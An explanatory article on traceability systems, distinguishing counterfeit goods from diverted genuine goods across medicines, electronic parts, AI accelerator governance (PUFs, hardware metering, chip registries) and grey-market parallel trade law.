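# Diversion of Genuine Items versus Counterfeiting in the Design of Traceability Systems

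## Counterfeit, genuine and diverted: the questions a tracking system can answer

A traceability system is a set of records that can be used to work out who has held an item or where it is now. Companies keep such records for food, clothing, medicines and technical equipment so that they can recall a bad batch, satisfy a regulator or catch fakes. GS1, the standards organisation that maintains a widely used family of product barcodes, takes the definition in its *Global Traceability Standard* (2017) from the quality standard ISO 9001: traceability is "the ability to trace the history, application or location of an object".

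A product in a supply chain may be counterfeit, meaning a fake that someone passes off as real, or diverted, meaning a real item that has gone somewhere the rules did not allow. People use the word "traceability" for remedies to either problem, but the remedies differ. A hologram or a chemical test can expose a fake but cannot show where a real item has been.

### What the words mean

An item is genuine if its stated maker made it or gave someone else permission to make it. If a contract factory makes more chips than its customer ordered, the extra chips are not genuine, even though they come from the same production line as the genuine ones. A counterfeit is an item whose maker, model, condition or history is misrepresented. Diversion is the movement of a genuine item to a place, owner or use that a contract, law or treaty does not allow.

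Official definitions of "counterfeit" differ in scope. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for firms that make and sell medicines, *Definitions of Suspect Product and Illegitimate Product for Verification Obligations* (2023), defines a counterfeit drug narrowly, as one that carries another company's name or mark without authorisation and so passes falsely as that company's product. The US Department of Defense's contract clause *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023) uses a wider definition for electronics, covering any unauthorised copy, substitute or alteration that someone knowingly passes off as an authentic, unmodified part. This includes a used part presented as new, and a false serial number or date code. Under Directive 2011/62/EU (2011), the European Union's law on falsified medicines, a medicine is falsified if its identity, source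 or history is falsely represented, and its history includes the records of the distribution channels.

The FDA treats diversion under a separate heading, which covers two main situations. A product may leave the US supply chain and then re-enter it, for instance after a pharmacy has dispensed it to a patient, or a trading partner may bring in a product labelled for sale abroad. There are exceptions, and a foreign-labelled product is generally not considered diverted if it arrived because the FDA acted to relieve a shortage. Examining the tablets cannot show whether this exception applies, because they are identical either way.

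A diverted item does not have to cross a border. The OECD reproduces a definition from the Pharmaceutical Security Institute, an industry body, that begins with a genuine medicine intended for one country and illegally sold in another. The OECD adds diversion within a single city, where someone takes medicines discounted for one group of patients and sells them to another group on an open market. "Place" in the table below therefore has to include the permitted owner and the permitted use.

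| | Where the rules allow it | Where the rules do not allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | A box of medicine in the pharmacy that ordered it | The same box, labelled for one country and illegally sold in another |
| Not genuine | A fake box that a wholesaler has unwittingly delivered to a licensed pharmacy | A fake box on a street stall |

A counterfeit has no permitted place of its own, so the bottom row refers to the places where the item it imitates could lawfully be. The two faults are then logically independent. A genuine box can be in either column, and a box in a licensed pharmacy can be in either row. The faults may still be statistically related, since thieves and forgers may well use the same sales channels.

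### Three questions

Anyone who runs or inspects a supply chain may want to ask:

1. Is this item real?
2. Where has it been, and where is it now?
3. Are all the items accounted for?

Answering the first question requires authentication, which means checking a mark that is hard to copy or testing the item itself. The second requires a record of the item's movements. GS1 distinguishes tracing, which follows an item back through its history to its origin, from tracking, which follows it forward to its later locations. The third requires a reliable count of how many items exist, to compare with the number that someone can find.

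The questions also differ in what the person asking can examine. A customs officer checking whether a box is genuine has the box, but an auditor checking whether every box is accounted for can't expect anyone to present the missing ones, if there are any. Authenticating a thousand boxes would not reveal that another exists. Nuclear inspectors distinguish the correctness of a declaration (every entry is true) from its completeness (nothing is left out), and the third question is about completeness.

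### One numbered box, from factory to buyer

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 boxes of a medicine, and consider box number 4471.

At the end of the production line, a printer puts the number on the box in a code that a scanner can read. Serialization gives each item its own number, so that it can be told apart from others of its kind. Many goods are not serialized. GS1 distinguishes a code that every unit of a product shares, a code for a batch, and a code for one individual unit. With a shared code, a shop can record that it sold a box, but not which one. The factory also enters 4471 in a registry, which lists the serial numbers with the holder or place for each. These entries provide the total needed to answer the third question, because nobody further down the chain can tell from the boxes they handle whether the factory made 10,000 or 10,200.

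Workers then pack box 4471 into a case and stack the case on a pallet. The case and pallet also have numbers, and the workers record which boxes are in which case and which cases are on which pallet. After that, one scan of the pallet label counts as a scan of every box on it. In GS1's worked example, the driver scans the pallets while loading them, which links them to the truck, so tracking the truck also tracks the goods. This saves a great deal of labour, but the system only infers each box's location from the pallet's. If a thief opens the case on the road and takes out box 4471, later scans of the pallet will still record the box as being on it.

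Each reading is a scan event, an entry someone creates by reading a number at a known point. EPCIS, the GS1 standard for sharing these entries, covers the "what, when, where, why and how" of an item. The "why" is the business reason, such as shipping or receiving, and shows when custody changes. Custody means physical possession, which is separate from ownership. The haulier has custody of box 4471 for two days but never owns it.

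Between scans, the registry holds only an item's last known location, and scans can be far apart. ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026) describes six pallets of computer hardware that a truck picked up as planned and that left Oakland for Texas on 29 August. Investigators lost track of the truck in San Bernardino County. The victim reported the crime to Oakland police on 13 September, fifteen days after the pallets left. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, citing NBC, reports more than $100 million in such thefts since June 2026.

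If box 4471 does arrive, a clerk at the wholesaler scans the pallet in, and anyone who can see the entry can answer the second question. The factory may not be able to see it. GS1 notes that makers typically do not know the routes that individual items take, because those routes emerge from ordinary trade and nobody plans them in advance. In the simplest arrangement, each firm keeps its own records and knows only its direct suppliers and customers, so an investigator has to go from firm to firm. In a centralised arrangement, all the firms report to one repository, and a single query can be enough if every firm did report.

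Finally, a pharmacist scans box 4471 before handing it over. If the registry lists the number as issued and not yet sold, the pharmacist has some evidence that the box is real. But the scan checks only the number, not the tablets, so a fake box with a copied valid number will also pass until the number turns up twice. If 4471 is scanned in two distant cities on one afternoon, at least one of the boxes is a copy or someone has made a false entry, but the scans do not show which. Tracking usually stops after the sale because the people who buy and use a product seldom take part in the system.

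The first question can thus come up at any step where someone has the box in hand, and the second has an answer only as good as the latest scan. The third has to wait for a count. Suppose that after a year the registry shows 6,200 boxes sold and 150 destroyed, which should leave 3,650 in stock. Stocktakers visit every warehouse and pharmacy and find 3,640:

10,000 issued − 6,200 sold − 150 destroyed − 3,640 found = 10 missing

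The subtraction does not explain the gap. A thief may have taken ten boxes, or a clerk may have forgotten to record ten sales. The FDA recognises that some product is lost or missing without meeting its definition of stolen, and says firms should look into the circumstances. The result also depends on the 3,640 boxes being genuine. If someone puts ten convincing fakes on the shelves with the missing boxes' serial numbers, the gap falls to zero even though ten genuine boxes are gone. A reliable count therefore requires authentication, although authentication cannot itself find a missing item.

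### Items that strain the definitions

A stolen genuine item is still genuine, but its new holder is not legally allowed to have it. It is therefore diverted in the broad sense, although the FDA lists "stolen" and "diverted" separately. The FDA's definition of stolen product also covers packaging alone, such as an empty bottle or outer carton. Stolen packaging is dangerous because a fake in a real carton with a real number can easily pass as genuine.

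One case from Italy involved nearly every category. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Stolen vials of medicine in Italy*, the agency learned in April 2014 that thieves had taken medicines from hospitals and from shipments in transit. The medicines then reached wholesalers and parallel importers in several EU countries under false credentials. Investigators came to believe that the thefts involved more than 80 medicines. Some vials of the cancer drug Herceptin showed signs of tampering: they contained liquid instead of powder, or their batch numbers did not match the outer package. The agency would not regard any of the stolen medicines as safe or effective, because nobody knew how they had been stored. A vial could start out genuine and in its proper place, then be stolen and diverted, and later be falsified, so a cell in the table describes an item only at one moment.

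Used goods sold as new are harder to classify. heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives* reports that hundreds of readers told the German technology site they had paid for new disks and received used ones. The drives had probably stored data in China for the cryptocurrency Chia. Reselling them was legal, but the fraud began when someone erased the usage statistics and put the drives back into shops as new. Seagate had made the drives, so they would pass a test of the maker's identity, yet the Pentagon's definition of counterfeit electronic parts plainly covers this kind of deception. Both verdicts are reasonable because the first is about who made the drives and the second is about whether they were new.

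The serial numbers did not protect buyers either. According to heise's *Ironwolf also affected*, the fraudsters later gave old drives the serial numbers of newer ones with plenty of warranty left, and probably used each number several times. A buyer who looked up such a number would have found a valid entry. A separate internal log on the drives still held the true operating hours.

An item with forged papers may itself be sound. The UK's Serious Fraud Office found that AOG Technics, a British trader, sold more than 60,000 aircraft engine parts between January 2019 and July 2023 with forged release certificates, which vouch for airworthiness. Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* adds that thousands of the parts were second-hand and that their papers gave a false origin and status. If a part did come from a working engine, the forgery still leaves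 the second question unanswered, because a laboratory can test the metal but cannot recover the part's history. By the wide definition such a part is counterfeit, because its papers misrepresent its past. It need not be diverted, since a part with a forged certificate can still go to a lawful buyer. In the medicine trade, the FDA would call the sale a fraudulent transaction if a trading partner had knowingly falsified the tracing information, but not if the false information was a clerical error.

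### Why place matters for AI chips

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives as examples GPUs (originally graphics chips), TPUs (Google's own design) and ASICs (chips built for one kind of task) above some threshold of computing power. Inspectors under a treaty limiting AI development would have to know where these chips are. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for continuous checks on chip use at declared sites, but those checks cannot cover undeclared chips. A hidden accelerator threatens such a treaty because it is genuine and works. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that owners can resell or move chips after export.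 Inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody in which the latest recorded holder answers for a diverted chip, backed by random audits. To count all the chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes a registry that follows each one from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear accountants track uranium. It argues that this is feasible because few plants can make such chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could make chips in the advanced class below 14 nanometres.

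## What electronics anti-counterfeiting tests establish

An inspector using a registry of AI chips needs a way to tell whether a given chip is the one registered. Electronics firms and armed forces already have several methods, which they developed to detect counterfeits.

Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, survey the field and cite an estimate that about 1% of semiconductor sales are counterfeit. They sort counterfeit chips into seven classes. The last column of the table follows from their descriptions.

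| Class | What happened | Is the chip physically genuine? |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | Someone took it off a used circuit board and sold it as new | Yes, but worn |
| Remarked | Someone removed the markings and printed false ones, for instance to sell a commercial-grade chip as defence-grade | Usually, but it is not the model on the label |
| Overproduced | A contract factory made more chips than the designer ordered and sold the extras | It is identical to a genuine chip, but the designer never authorised it |
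| Out of specification or defective | It failed its tests and someone sold it as good | Yes in origin, but it does not perform as promised |
| Cloned | Someone copied the design, by reverse engineering or from illegally obtained design files | No |
| Falsely documented | Someone forged its certificate or revision history | It may be |
| Tampered | Someone altered the chip, its package or its software, for instance to add a backdoor | Only in part |

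Clones are the only type of counterfeit chip that is entirely fake. Recycled and remarked chips made up more than 80% of reported counterfeiting incidents, according to a 2010 article that Guin and colleagues cite, so most of the counterfeits in that count were real chips with false labels or concealed prior use.

None of the seven classes covers a new, working, correctly labelled chip shipped to a forbidden buyer. The nearest case is a reject stolen from the factory and sold, which the survey counts as counterfeit because it is defective; theft alone would not make it counterfeit.

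### Inspecting parts and choosing suppliers

Laboratory inspection usually begins with a microscope that magnifies less than ten times. The technician looks for bent leads, leftover solder, scratches and traces of an older marking under the new one. On one Intel chip in the survey, the imprint of a heat sink showed that it had been used before. X-rays then show the die (the piece of silicon inside) and its wiring without opening the package. The technician compares the die and wiring with those of a reference part known to be good or, if there is none, with other parts from the same lot. One lot contained dies of two different sizes.

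Electrical tests can detect wear that is not visible under a microscope. Transistors slow down as they age. One method trains a statistical classifier only on measurements from new chips, so that used chips register as outliers.

These tests are slow and fallible. Examining a single part with an electron microscope typically takes more than eight hours, and some tests destroy the part. Guin and colleagues also report that one laboratory judged a chip counterfeit and another judged the same chip authentic.

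SAE International, an engineering standards body, wrote AS6171 to make anti-counterfeiting tests more uniform. It applies when a buyer has decided to use parts whose chain of custody is unknown, or has some other reason for suspicion. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) states in its scope that "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic". Confirming authenticity would require a known, unbroken chain of custody back to the original or an authorised manufacturer. A failed test is therefore evidence of a counterfeit, but a pass means only that the laboratory found nothing wrong. The German distributor DIN Media lists the revised edition, *Test Methods Standard* (2018), as current. SAE International reaffirmed the part on electrical tests, *AS6171/7* (2016), in June 2022.

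AS5553, a companion standard, is for organisations that buy parts and build them into equipment. SAE International first issued it in 2009, and the latest revision, *AS5553E*, is dated 13 November 2025. The standard is risk-based, so the precautions depend on how critical the equipment is.

The US Department of Defense puts similar duties into its contracts. Its clause *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023) sets an order in which contractors must look for suppliers:

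1. If the part is in production or in stock there, the contractor buys from the original manufacturer, an authorised supplier, or a firm that obtains such parts only from those two.
2. If the part is out of production and none of them has it, the contractor may use another supplier that it has vetted, but must answer for the authenticity of the parts.
3. If neither route works, the contractor must notify the government and then inspect, test and authenticate the part. The same applies if the contractor cannot confirm that the part is unused.

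A contractor that is neither the part's manufacturer nor an authorised supplier must also have a process for tracking the part from the original manufacturer until the government accepts the product. If the contractor cannot establish that history, it must test the part instead.

A recent overhaul of US procurement left these rules in place. Since 1 February 2026, contracting officers have worked from DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, which replaces the codified chapter but keeps the January 2023 text of this clause and of the companion clause on detecting counterfeits. The deviation stays in force until DoD rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul*, from the law firm Wiley, describes formal rulemaking as the next phase.

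### Marks and built-in identities

A manufacturer or distributor can also add a mark to the chip that a forger would struggle to copy. In DNA marking, a firm scrambles plant DNA into a new sequence, mixes it into ink and prints the ink on the package. An inspector first checks whether the ink glows under a particular light, then sends a sample to a laboratory, which looks for the sequence in a database. Nanorods, which are less than 100 nanometres long, can form a similar mark. They are arranged in a known pattern, but their exact angles and lengths differ from mark to mark.

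Guin and colleagues note that the Pentagon had recently mandated DNA marks to track components through the supply chain. The ink cannot do that without scan records. Forgers may also be able to imitate the glow, and the full laboratory test is slow and costly. But package marks can protect chips that are no longer in production, because a firm can authenticate an old chip once and then mark it. The other defences in the survey work only if the designer builds them into a new chip.

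One anti-counterfeiting test uses a secret key stored in the chip's memory. *Physical Unclonable Functions (PUFs) and Secure Processors* (Devadas, 2009) describes how a verifier sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key. A valid signature shows that the signer has the key. But an attacker who opens the chip may be able to read the key from memory and put it in another device.

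A physical unclonable function, or PUF, avoids storing the secret. It is a circuit whose output depends on the small accidental differences that make each chip unique, even among chips from the same production line. Herder, Yu and colleagues call it a silicon "biometric" in *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*. They trace the idea to a Cold War proposal for identifying nuclear weapons. Inspectors would spray a weapon with tiny reflective particles, light it from several angles and record the patterns, then check at a later inspection that the patterns were the same.

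In mathematical terms a PUF takes an input *c*, the challenge, and returns an output *r*, the response:

*r* = *f*(*c*)

The function *f* differs from chip to chip. A "weak" PUF accepts only a few challenges, sometimes just one. One type uses the pattern of ones and zeros that appears in a memory block when it powers up. Anyone who learned that pattern could imitate the chip, so designers keep it secret and derive a cryptographic key from it. A "strong" PUF accepts so many challenges that nobody could record all the responses in a reasonable time, so a verifier can send it challenges directly.

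### One challenge and one response

The arbiter PUF is a strong PUF that races two signals through a chain of switches. The challenge, a 128-bit string, sets the switches and so determines the two routes. The routes have the same nominal length, but manufacturing differences make one signal arrive slightly earlier, and a latch at the end outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on which signal arrives first. With 128 such circuits side by side, the chip returns a 128-bit response.

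Suppose a verifier wants to check a chip that the registry lists as number 17.

1. Before the chip leaves the factory, a party whom the verifier trusts sends it many random challenges and stores each one with its response. One stored pair is (*c*₁, *r*₁).
2. Months later the verifier picks *c*₁, which nobody has used since, and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip runs its races and returns *r*′ = *f*₁₇(*c*₁).
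4. The verifier counts the bits in which *r*′ differs from *r*₁. Electrical noise flips a few bits even in the right chip, so suppose the verifier accepts up to ten differences out of 128.
5. The verifier crosses *c*₁ off the list, so that an eavesdropper who recorded the response cannot reuse it.

A wrong chip is very unlikely to pass. If each of its bits matched *r*₁ only by chance, like the toss of a coin, the probability of ten or fewer differences would be

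Σ C(128, *k*) / 2¹²⁸ for *k* = 0 to 10, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁵

Real response bits are not perfectly independent, so old responses may help someone predict new ones. Anyone who could predict them reliably could pass the test without the chip. Herder and colleagues therefore include resistance to such prediction in their definition of a strong physical unclonable function (PUF).

A matching response shows that whoever answered could produce chip 17's response to c₁ at the time of the check. If the stored pairs are genuine and nobody can copy or predict *f*₁₇, the answer must have come from chip 17. The match does not show who holds the chip, which building it is in, what it is computing or whether a chip 18 exists.

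An inspector who plugs the chip into a trusted reader also knows where the chip is, but only from being in the room. An inspector testing it over a network does not, since a dummy server in the declared building could forward the challenge to the real chip somewhere else. An early optical PUF, a small block of epoxy and glass beads that scattered laser light, had a related weakness. Because it was a separate object, someone could move it from one processor to another, and the second processor would then pass as the first. Silicon PUFs largely solve this by being part of the chip.

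### Why a diverted chip passes

Suppose chip 17 is required to stay in a data centre in Norway, but its owner secretly moves it to a warehouse in another country. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, *c*₂. The chip returns *f*₁₇(*c*₂), as it would have in Norway, because its location is not an input to the function. The verifier accepts the response. A signature made with a stored key would also be equally valid in both places.

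Temperature and supply voltage do affect a PUF's responses somewhat, because they change the speed of its circuits. Designers treat this as a fault, since a PUF should respond the same way wherever it is. They compare two identical paths, so that heat slows both about equally, and use error correction to remove the remaining variation.

The argument applies to laboratory inspection and package marks as well:

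1. The result of an authentication test depends only on properties of the item and on reference data about it.
2. Diversion changes the item's place, owner or use, but none of those properties.
3. The result is therefore the same before and after diversion, so the test cannot detect it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so any exception has to break one of them.

Guin and colleagues describe sensors that count a chip's clock cycles and store the count in memory that a counterfeiter cannot erase. If a rule requires a chip to stay unused in storage, the count can show that someone has run it, which is diversion to a forbidden use. For a chip that its owner is allowed to run, the count shows how long it ran but not where.

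Purchasing rules are an exception to the first premise because they require checks on records of the item's past as well as on the item itself. The Pentagon's traceability requirement could expose some diverted parts, since a part that left the authorised channel and later came back might have a gap in its paper trail. But the gap counts as a warning of counterfeiting, so the contractor's duty is to test the part, and a genuine part will probably pass. The clause does not then require the contractor to find out where the part had been. The tracking also ends when the government accepts the product, and it covers only parts offered for sale to a defence contractor, which excludes a chip that disappears into a foreign warehouse.

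A purchasing rule can also be based on origin alone. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) describes a proposal to bar US agencies, with limited exceptions, from buying products that contain certain chips from three Chinese makers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The ban would take effect on 23 December 2027. Buyers would have to know who made a chip, because even an authentic SMIC chip could fall under the ban.

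The other exception is a check that also logs where the query came from. If the verifier's server records a network address in Norway when chip 17 answers on Monday and one in another country when it answers on Tuesday, the verifier has good reason to investigate. However, this evidence comes from the connection, and the owner may be able to disguise it by routing traffic through the permitted site. Location checks built on chip identity try to address this weakness by timing the reply.

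A log also has no record of a chip that nobody queries. Requiring every chip to respond to a check once a day would help, because a missed check would then be a lead, though a weak one, since broken chips also miss checks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that US export controls on AI chips depend on someone being able to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do so. Better authentication would not make this diversion detectable.

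### Overproduction, and a defence that counts

Overproduction is the hardest case for a physical test. *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) illustrates the problem with Alice, who designs a chip, and Bob, a factory owner she pays to make *N*ₐ copies. Bob needs a mask, the master pattern from which he prints the circuit. Once he has it, extra copies cost him little, so he makes *N*ₐ + *N*ᵦ and sells the surplus himself.

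The surplus chips are physically identical to the ones Alice ordered, so an X-ray of one will match the reference part. They have no wear, false markings or small mistakes from a copied design, and examining them under a microscope cannot show that Alice never agreed to them.

A PUF can still catch the surplus, and Guin and colleagues list it among the defences against overproduction. The extra chips have working fingerprints, but if the trusted party enrolled only the *N*ₐ chips that Alice ordered, those fingerprints are missing from the database. The defence therefore depends on who controls enrolment, because the surplus would pass if Bob could enrol chips without Alice's knowledge.

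In *Hardware Metering*, Koushanfar defines metering as a set of methods for tracking chips after fabrication, and presents it as an answer to designers' reliance on contract factories, mostly abroad. These methods can track a chip without following it from place to place. In passive metering, the designer gives each chip an identity and registers it, so that an unregistered chip can be recognised if it turns up. In active metering, each chip is locked when it comes off the line and does not work until the designer supplies a key.

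Alkabani and Koushanfar's scheme, the first active one, hides the lock in the chip's control logic. A chip's controller moves between a fixed number of states, such as waiting, reading and writing, and it stores its current state in *k* bits. Those bits can represent 2*ᵏ* states, but the original design needs only *m* of them. Alice turns the spare ones into a maze:

1. She adds many extra states to the design, with routes that lead from them to the normal starting state. Only she has the map.
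2. Bob manufactures the chips. A small circuit in each one uses manufacturing differences to choose the state in which that chip powers up.
3. Because 2*ᵏ* is far larger than *m*, the chip almost certainly wakes up somewhere in the maze, where it does nothing useful.
4. Bob reads out the state and sends it to Alice.
5. Alice looks up a route from that state to the starting state and sends Bob the sequence of inputs that follows it. This sequence is the key.

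The paper's small example has 5 original states and 27 added ones, for a total of 32, or 2⁵. A chip that powered up in a random state would be in a working one 5 times in 32, far too often for a lock. With 30 bits and the same 5 working states, the chance would fall to 5/2³⁰, or about one in 215 million. Bob could look for an unlocking sequence by trial and error, but the number of possible input sequences grows exponentially. A key for one chip will generally not unlock another, because the other starts in a different state.

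Since Bob has to ask Alice for every key, she knows how many chips can work. If she ordered 10,000 chips and he asks for 10,200 keys, she will want to know why. Metering thus gives the designer a production total that does not depend on the factory's own report, which no examination of individual chips could provide.

The total can still be wrong about how many good chips exist, because some chips fail. Guin and colleagues warn that a dishonest factory can claim a lower yield, the share of chips that work, than it really achieves. Suppose Alice needs 10,000 good chips. Bob makes 12,500 and obtains a key for each so that he can test them. In truth 1,250 fail, but he reports 2,500 failures, delivers 10,000 chips and keeps the other 1,250, which work. Alice's books balance:

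12,500 keys − 2,500 reported failures − 10,000 delivered = 0

A scheme called the secure split test removes this opportunity by having the designer, rather than the factory, decide whether each chip passes. Each chip generates a random number, which the factory sends to the designer. The designer alters it in a secret way and returns a temporary key that works only for testing. The factory runs the test and sends the chip's response to the designer, who judges it. The assembly plant repeats the test after packaging, and the designer issues the final key only after that second test. If Bob falsely reports that a good chip has failed, he never gets its final key, and the chip does not work.

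Guin and colleagues consider the method very efficient against overproduction. They also cautioned in 2014 that many of the defences they surveyed were promising but not used on real production lines.

Alice's count of unlocked chips does not depend on where they go afterwards. If one is stolen, it still works and the count is still correct. Alkabani and Koushanfar suggest that the scheme could also be useful after the sale. Alice keeps the identity and key of every chip she has unlocked, so she could monitor those that connect to the internet, and the design can include dead-end states that let her disable a chip remotely. Neither measure works if a thief keeps the chip offline.

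## Grey markets and parallel trade in genuine goods

A grey market is trade in genuine goods outside the authorised channel, which consists of the distributors and dealers a maker supplies under contract. Goods can reach the grey market without theft or forgery, through resale alone. When someone resells them across a border without the maker's consent, lawyers also call this parallel trade, and it is often legal.

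Manufacturers have tried for decades to find where their goods are diverted into grey markets, mostly by using serial numbers and sales records. Their experience is relevant to any tracking scheme because the goods are genuine and most of the people who hold them have no duty to report anything.

### Why goods leave the authorised channel

Many manufacturers charge more in some countries than in others. Grey trade rises and falls with exchange rates, price gaps and supply conditions, according to *Competing With Gray Markets* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

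Suppose a manufacturer sells a network switch to its dealers for $1,000 in country A and for $700 in country B, where buyers have less money. A dealer in B, who has promised to supply only local users, sells 200 switches to a trader for $730 each. The trader spends $70 per switch: $20 on freight and insurance, $30 on import duty and $20 as a reserve for returns, because the manufacturer may refuse to repair the switches. A shop in A, which would otherwise have paid $1,000 each, buys them for $900 each.

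900 − 730 − 70 = $100 margin per switch, or $20,000 on the consignment

The dealer gets $30 of the $300 price gap, $70 covers costs, and the trader and the shop get $100 each. The trade can be profitable whenever the gap is larger than the $70 it costs to move a switch. If B's currency loses a tenth of its value and the maker doesn't change its local price, the price in B falls from $700 to $630 in dollars and the gap grows to $370.

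Discounts can create a similar price gap within one country. KPMG's *Gray markets* (2016), a survey of technology companies, describes dealers who invent a customer, or exaggerate a real one's order, to obtain a deep discount and then sell the goods on the open market. Sometimes the maker's own sales staff agree to skip the checks to close a sale.

Surplus stock is another cause of grey markets. Makers often require dealers to order a minimum quantity and charge them for cancelling, so a dealer who has overestimated demand may prefer to sell the excess to a grey trader. Kayed (2019), in *Three Essays on the Brand-Channel Interface*, cites a study in which 93% of brand managers named excess stock, rather than price differences, as the main driver. In a shortage, authorised dealers who cannot get enough stock from the maker buy it on the grey market.

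### Contracts, export laws and lawful resale

| | Whom the rule binds | Example | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful parallel trade | Nobody | A student resells cheap foreign textbooks | None in law, though the maker may refuse warranty |
| Breach of a distribution contract | The dealer who signed it | An authorised dealer sells to an outside trader | Fines, lost discounts or the end of the contract |
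| Breach of an export law | Anyone who ships the goods | A wholesaler exports medicines despite a national ban | Seizure or prosecution by the state |

One consignment can fall under several rows. The dealer in country B broke a contract by supplying the trader. The trader was not a party to that contract, so if country A allows parallel imports and country B does not restrict exports, the trader has done nothing illegal. If the switches had needed an export licence, as many AI chips do, the trader could have committed a crime even though the goods and the payment were genuine.

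Manufacturers usually punish the dealer, because they can enforce the dealer's contract. By Kayed's account, Unilever sent about 70 letters to British wholesalers in 2009, demanding that they pay specified fines and promise not to trade in grey goods again. When Canadian dealers exported cars to the United States, General Motors and Ford charged them the difference in price between the two countries.

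### Exhaustion of rights

A maker might also try to use its patents, copyrights or trade marks to stop the trader. These rights usually end for a particular item when the owner sells it, which lawyers call exhaustion. Countries differ on whether a sale abroad has the same effect.

The leading US case on copyright is the Supreme Court's *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc* (2013). Supap Kirtsaeng, a Thai mathematics student in the United States, had friends and family buy English-language textbooks cheaply in Thailand and post them to him, and he resold them at a profit. Wiley had made the books for sale abroad and printed a notice in them forbidding export to other regions. A jury found that Kirtsaeng had infringed the copyright in eight titles and awarded Wiley $600,000. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, holding that the buyer of a lawfully made copy may resell it in the United States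 no matter where the publisher printed it. Justice Breyer added a practical reason, which was that courts need not try to enforce restrictions on "difficult-to-trace, readily movable goods".

The court extended the rule to patents in *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a reduced price to customers who agreed to use them once and not pass them on. Impression Products acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. According to Snell & Wilmer's *Supreme Court Decision Limits Post-Sale Restrictions by Patent Owners*, the justices ruled 8–0 that a sale within the United States exhausts the patent even if the seller attaches restrictions, and 7–1 that a sale abroad does too. Rantanen, on the patent law blog Patently-O, quotes the reasoning that an item in commerce should not carry a "legal cloud on title". Lexmark could still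 try to enforce its customer contracts, to which Impression Products was not a party, but Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017) notes that this may be difficult in practice.

American manufacturers can still block some grey-market imports at the border. Kayed notes that the tractor maker Deere and the machinery maker Caterpillar obtained orders in 2004 and 2009 barring unauthorised imports of their foreign machines.

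European trade mark law gives makers more control over imports. In October 1995 the Austrian firm Silhouette sold 21,000 out-of-fashion spectacle frames to a Bulgarian company for $261,450. It told its representative to instruct the buyer to resell them only in Bulgaria or the former Soviet Union. By December, Hartlauer, an Austrian discount chain that Silhouette refused to supply, was offering them in Austria. The European Court of Justice, in its *Judgment of the Court* (1998), held that a trade mark is exhausted only when the owner sells the goods, or consents to their sale, inside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Member states may not extend exhaustion to goods the owner has sold only outside that area. The provision is now Article 15(1) of the 2015 trade mark directive, according to IPPT's *European exhaustion of IP-rights*.

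Someone has to prove where the goods were first sold. Sztoldman's *CJEU rules (again) on shifting burden of proof in Hewlett-Packard case* (2024) explains that Hewlett-Packard's serial numbers included a code for the intended market, which only HP could read. The Polish reseller Senetic had bought HP equipment inside the European Economic Area from sellers who assured it that the goods could lawfully be sold there. IPPT's *CJEU, 18 January 2024; Trade mark exhaustion and burden of proof* (2024) reports the court's ruling that the burden of proof cannot rest on the reseller alone when the goods carry no label from which outsiders can identify the intended market and the maker distributes them through a closed network. A reseller who had to prove the goods' origin would probably have to name its supplier, and the maker could then cut that supplier off.

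None of these rulings prohibits a maker from recording serial numbers. But exhaustion removes the maker's power to veto a resale, and with it the power to demand the next buyer's name as a condition of consent. A contract can require the first buyer to report a sale, but it does not bind the next owner unless that owner signs a similar promise, so the duty to report ends at the first resale without one. To track goods further, a maker needs either a law that requires owners to report or a service, such as warranty repair, that owners want enough to identify themselves.

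### How makers trace a leak

An investigation often starts with a test purchase, in which an employee or agent uses another name to order the product from an unauthorised seller. The maker then looks up the serial number to find out which distributor received the unit. If the number contains a regional code, staff can see at once that a unit sold in Europe was meant for Asia.

KPMG reports cases in which two resellers claimed a rebate on the same serial number, so at least one claim was false. About 90% of the manufacturers in its survey used serial numbers to look for grey or counterfeit goods, but fewer than half required them for rebate claims. One manufacturer checked serial numbers only when something irregular came up, such as a tip from a whistle-blower.

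Repairs can show where a product ended up. Kayed describes carmakers that analyse warranty and maintenance jobs around the world by vehicle identification number, so a car built for Canada stands out when a garage in Texas services it. Makers also penalise grey trade by refusing warranty repairs. Mercedes-Benz announced in 2002 that it would not honour warranties on cars that grey traders had brought from Canada into the United States. Such refusals make diverted goods harder to trace, because owners who expect to be refused have less reason to bring the product in. The penalty may also be weak, because grey sellers often provide their own warranties and makers often repair suspected grey goods anyway to keep the customer.

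The maker of the network switches might buy ten of them from a website in country A and find that seven of the serial numbers lead to the dealer in B, who bought 500 in all, and three lead to other dealers. The maker then knows the last recorded buyer of each switch, but not who held it after that. The dealer in B may have sold the seven to the trader, or to a local firm that went bankrupt and whose stock the trader bought at auction.

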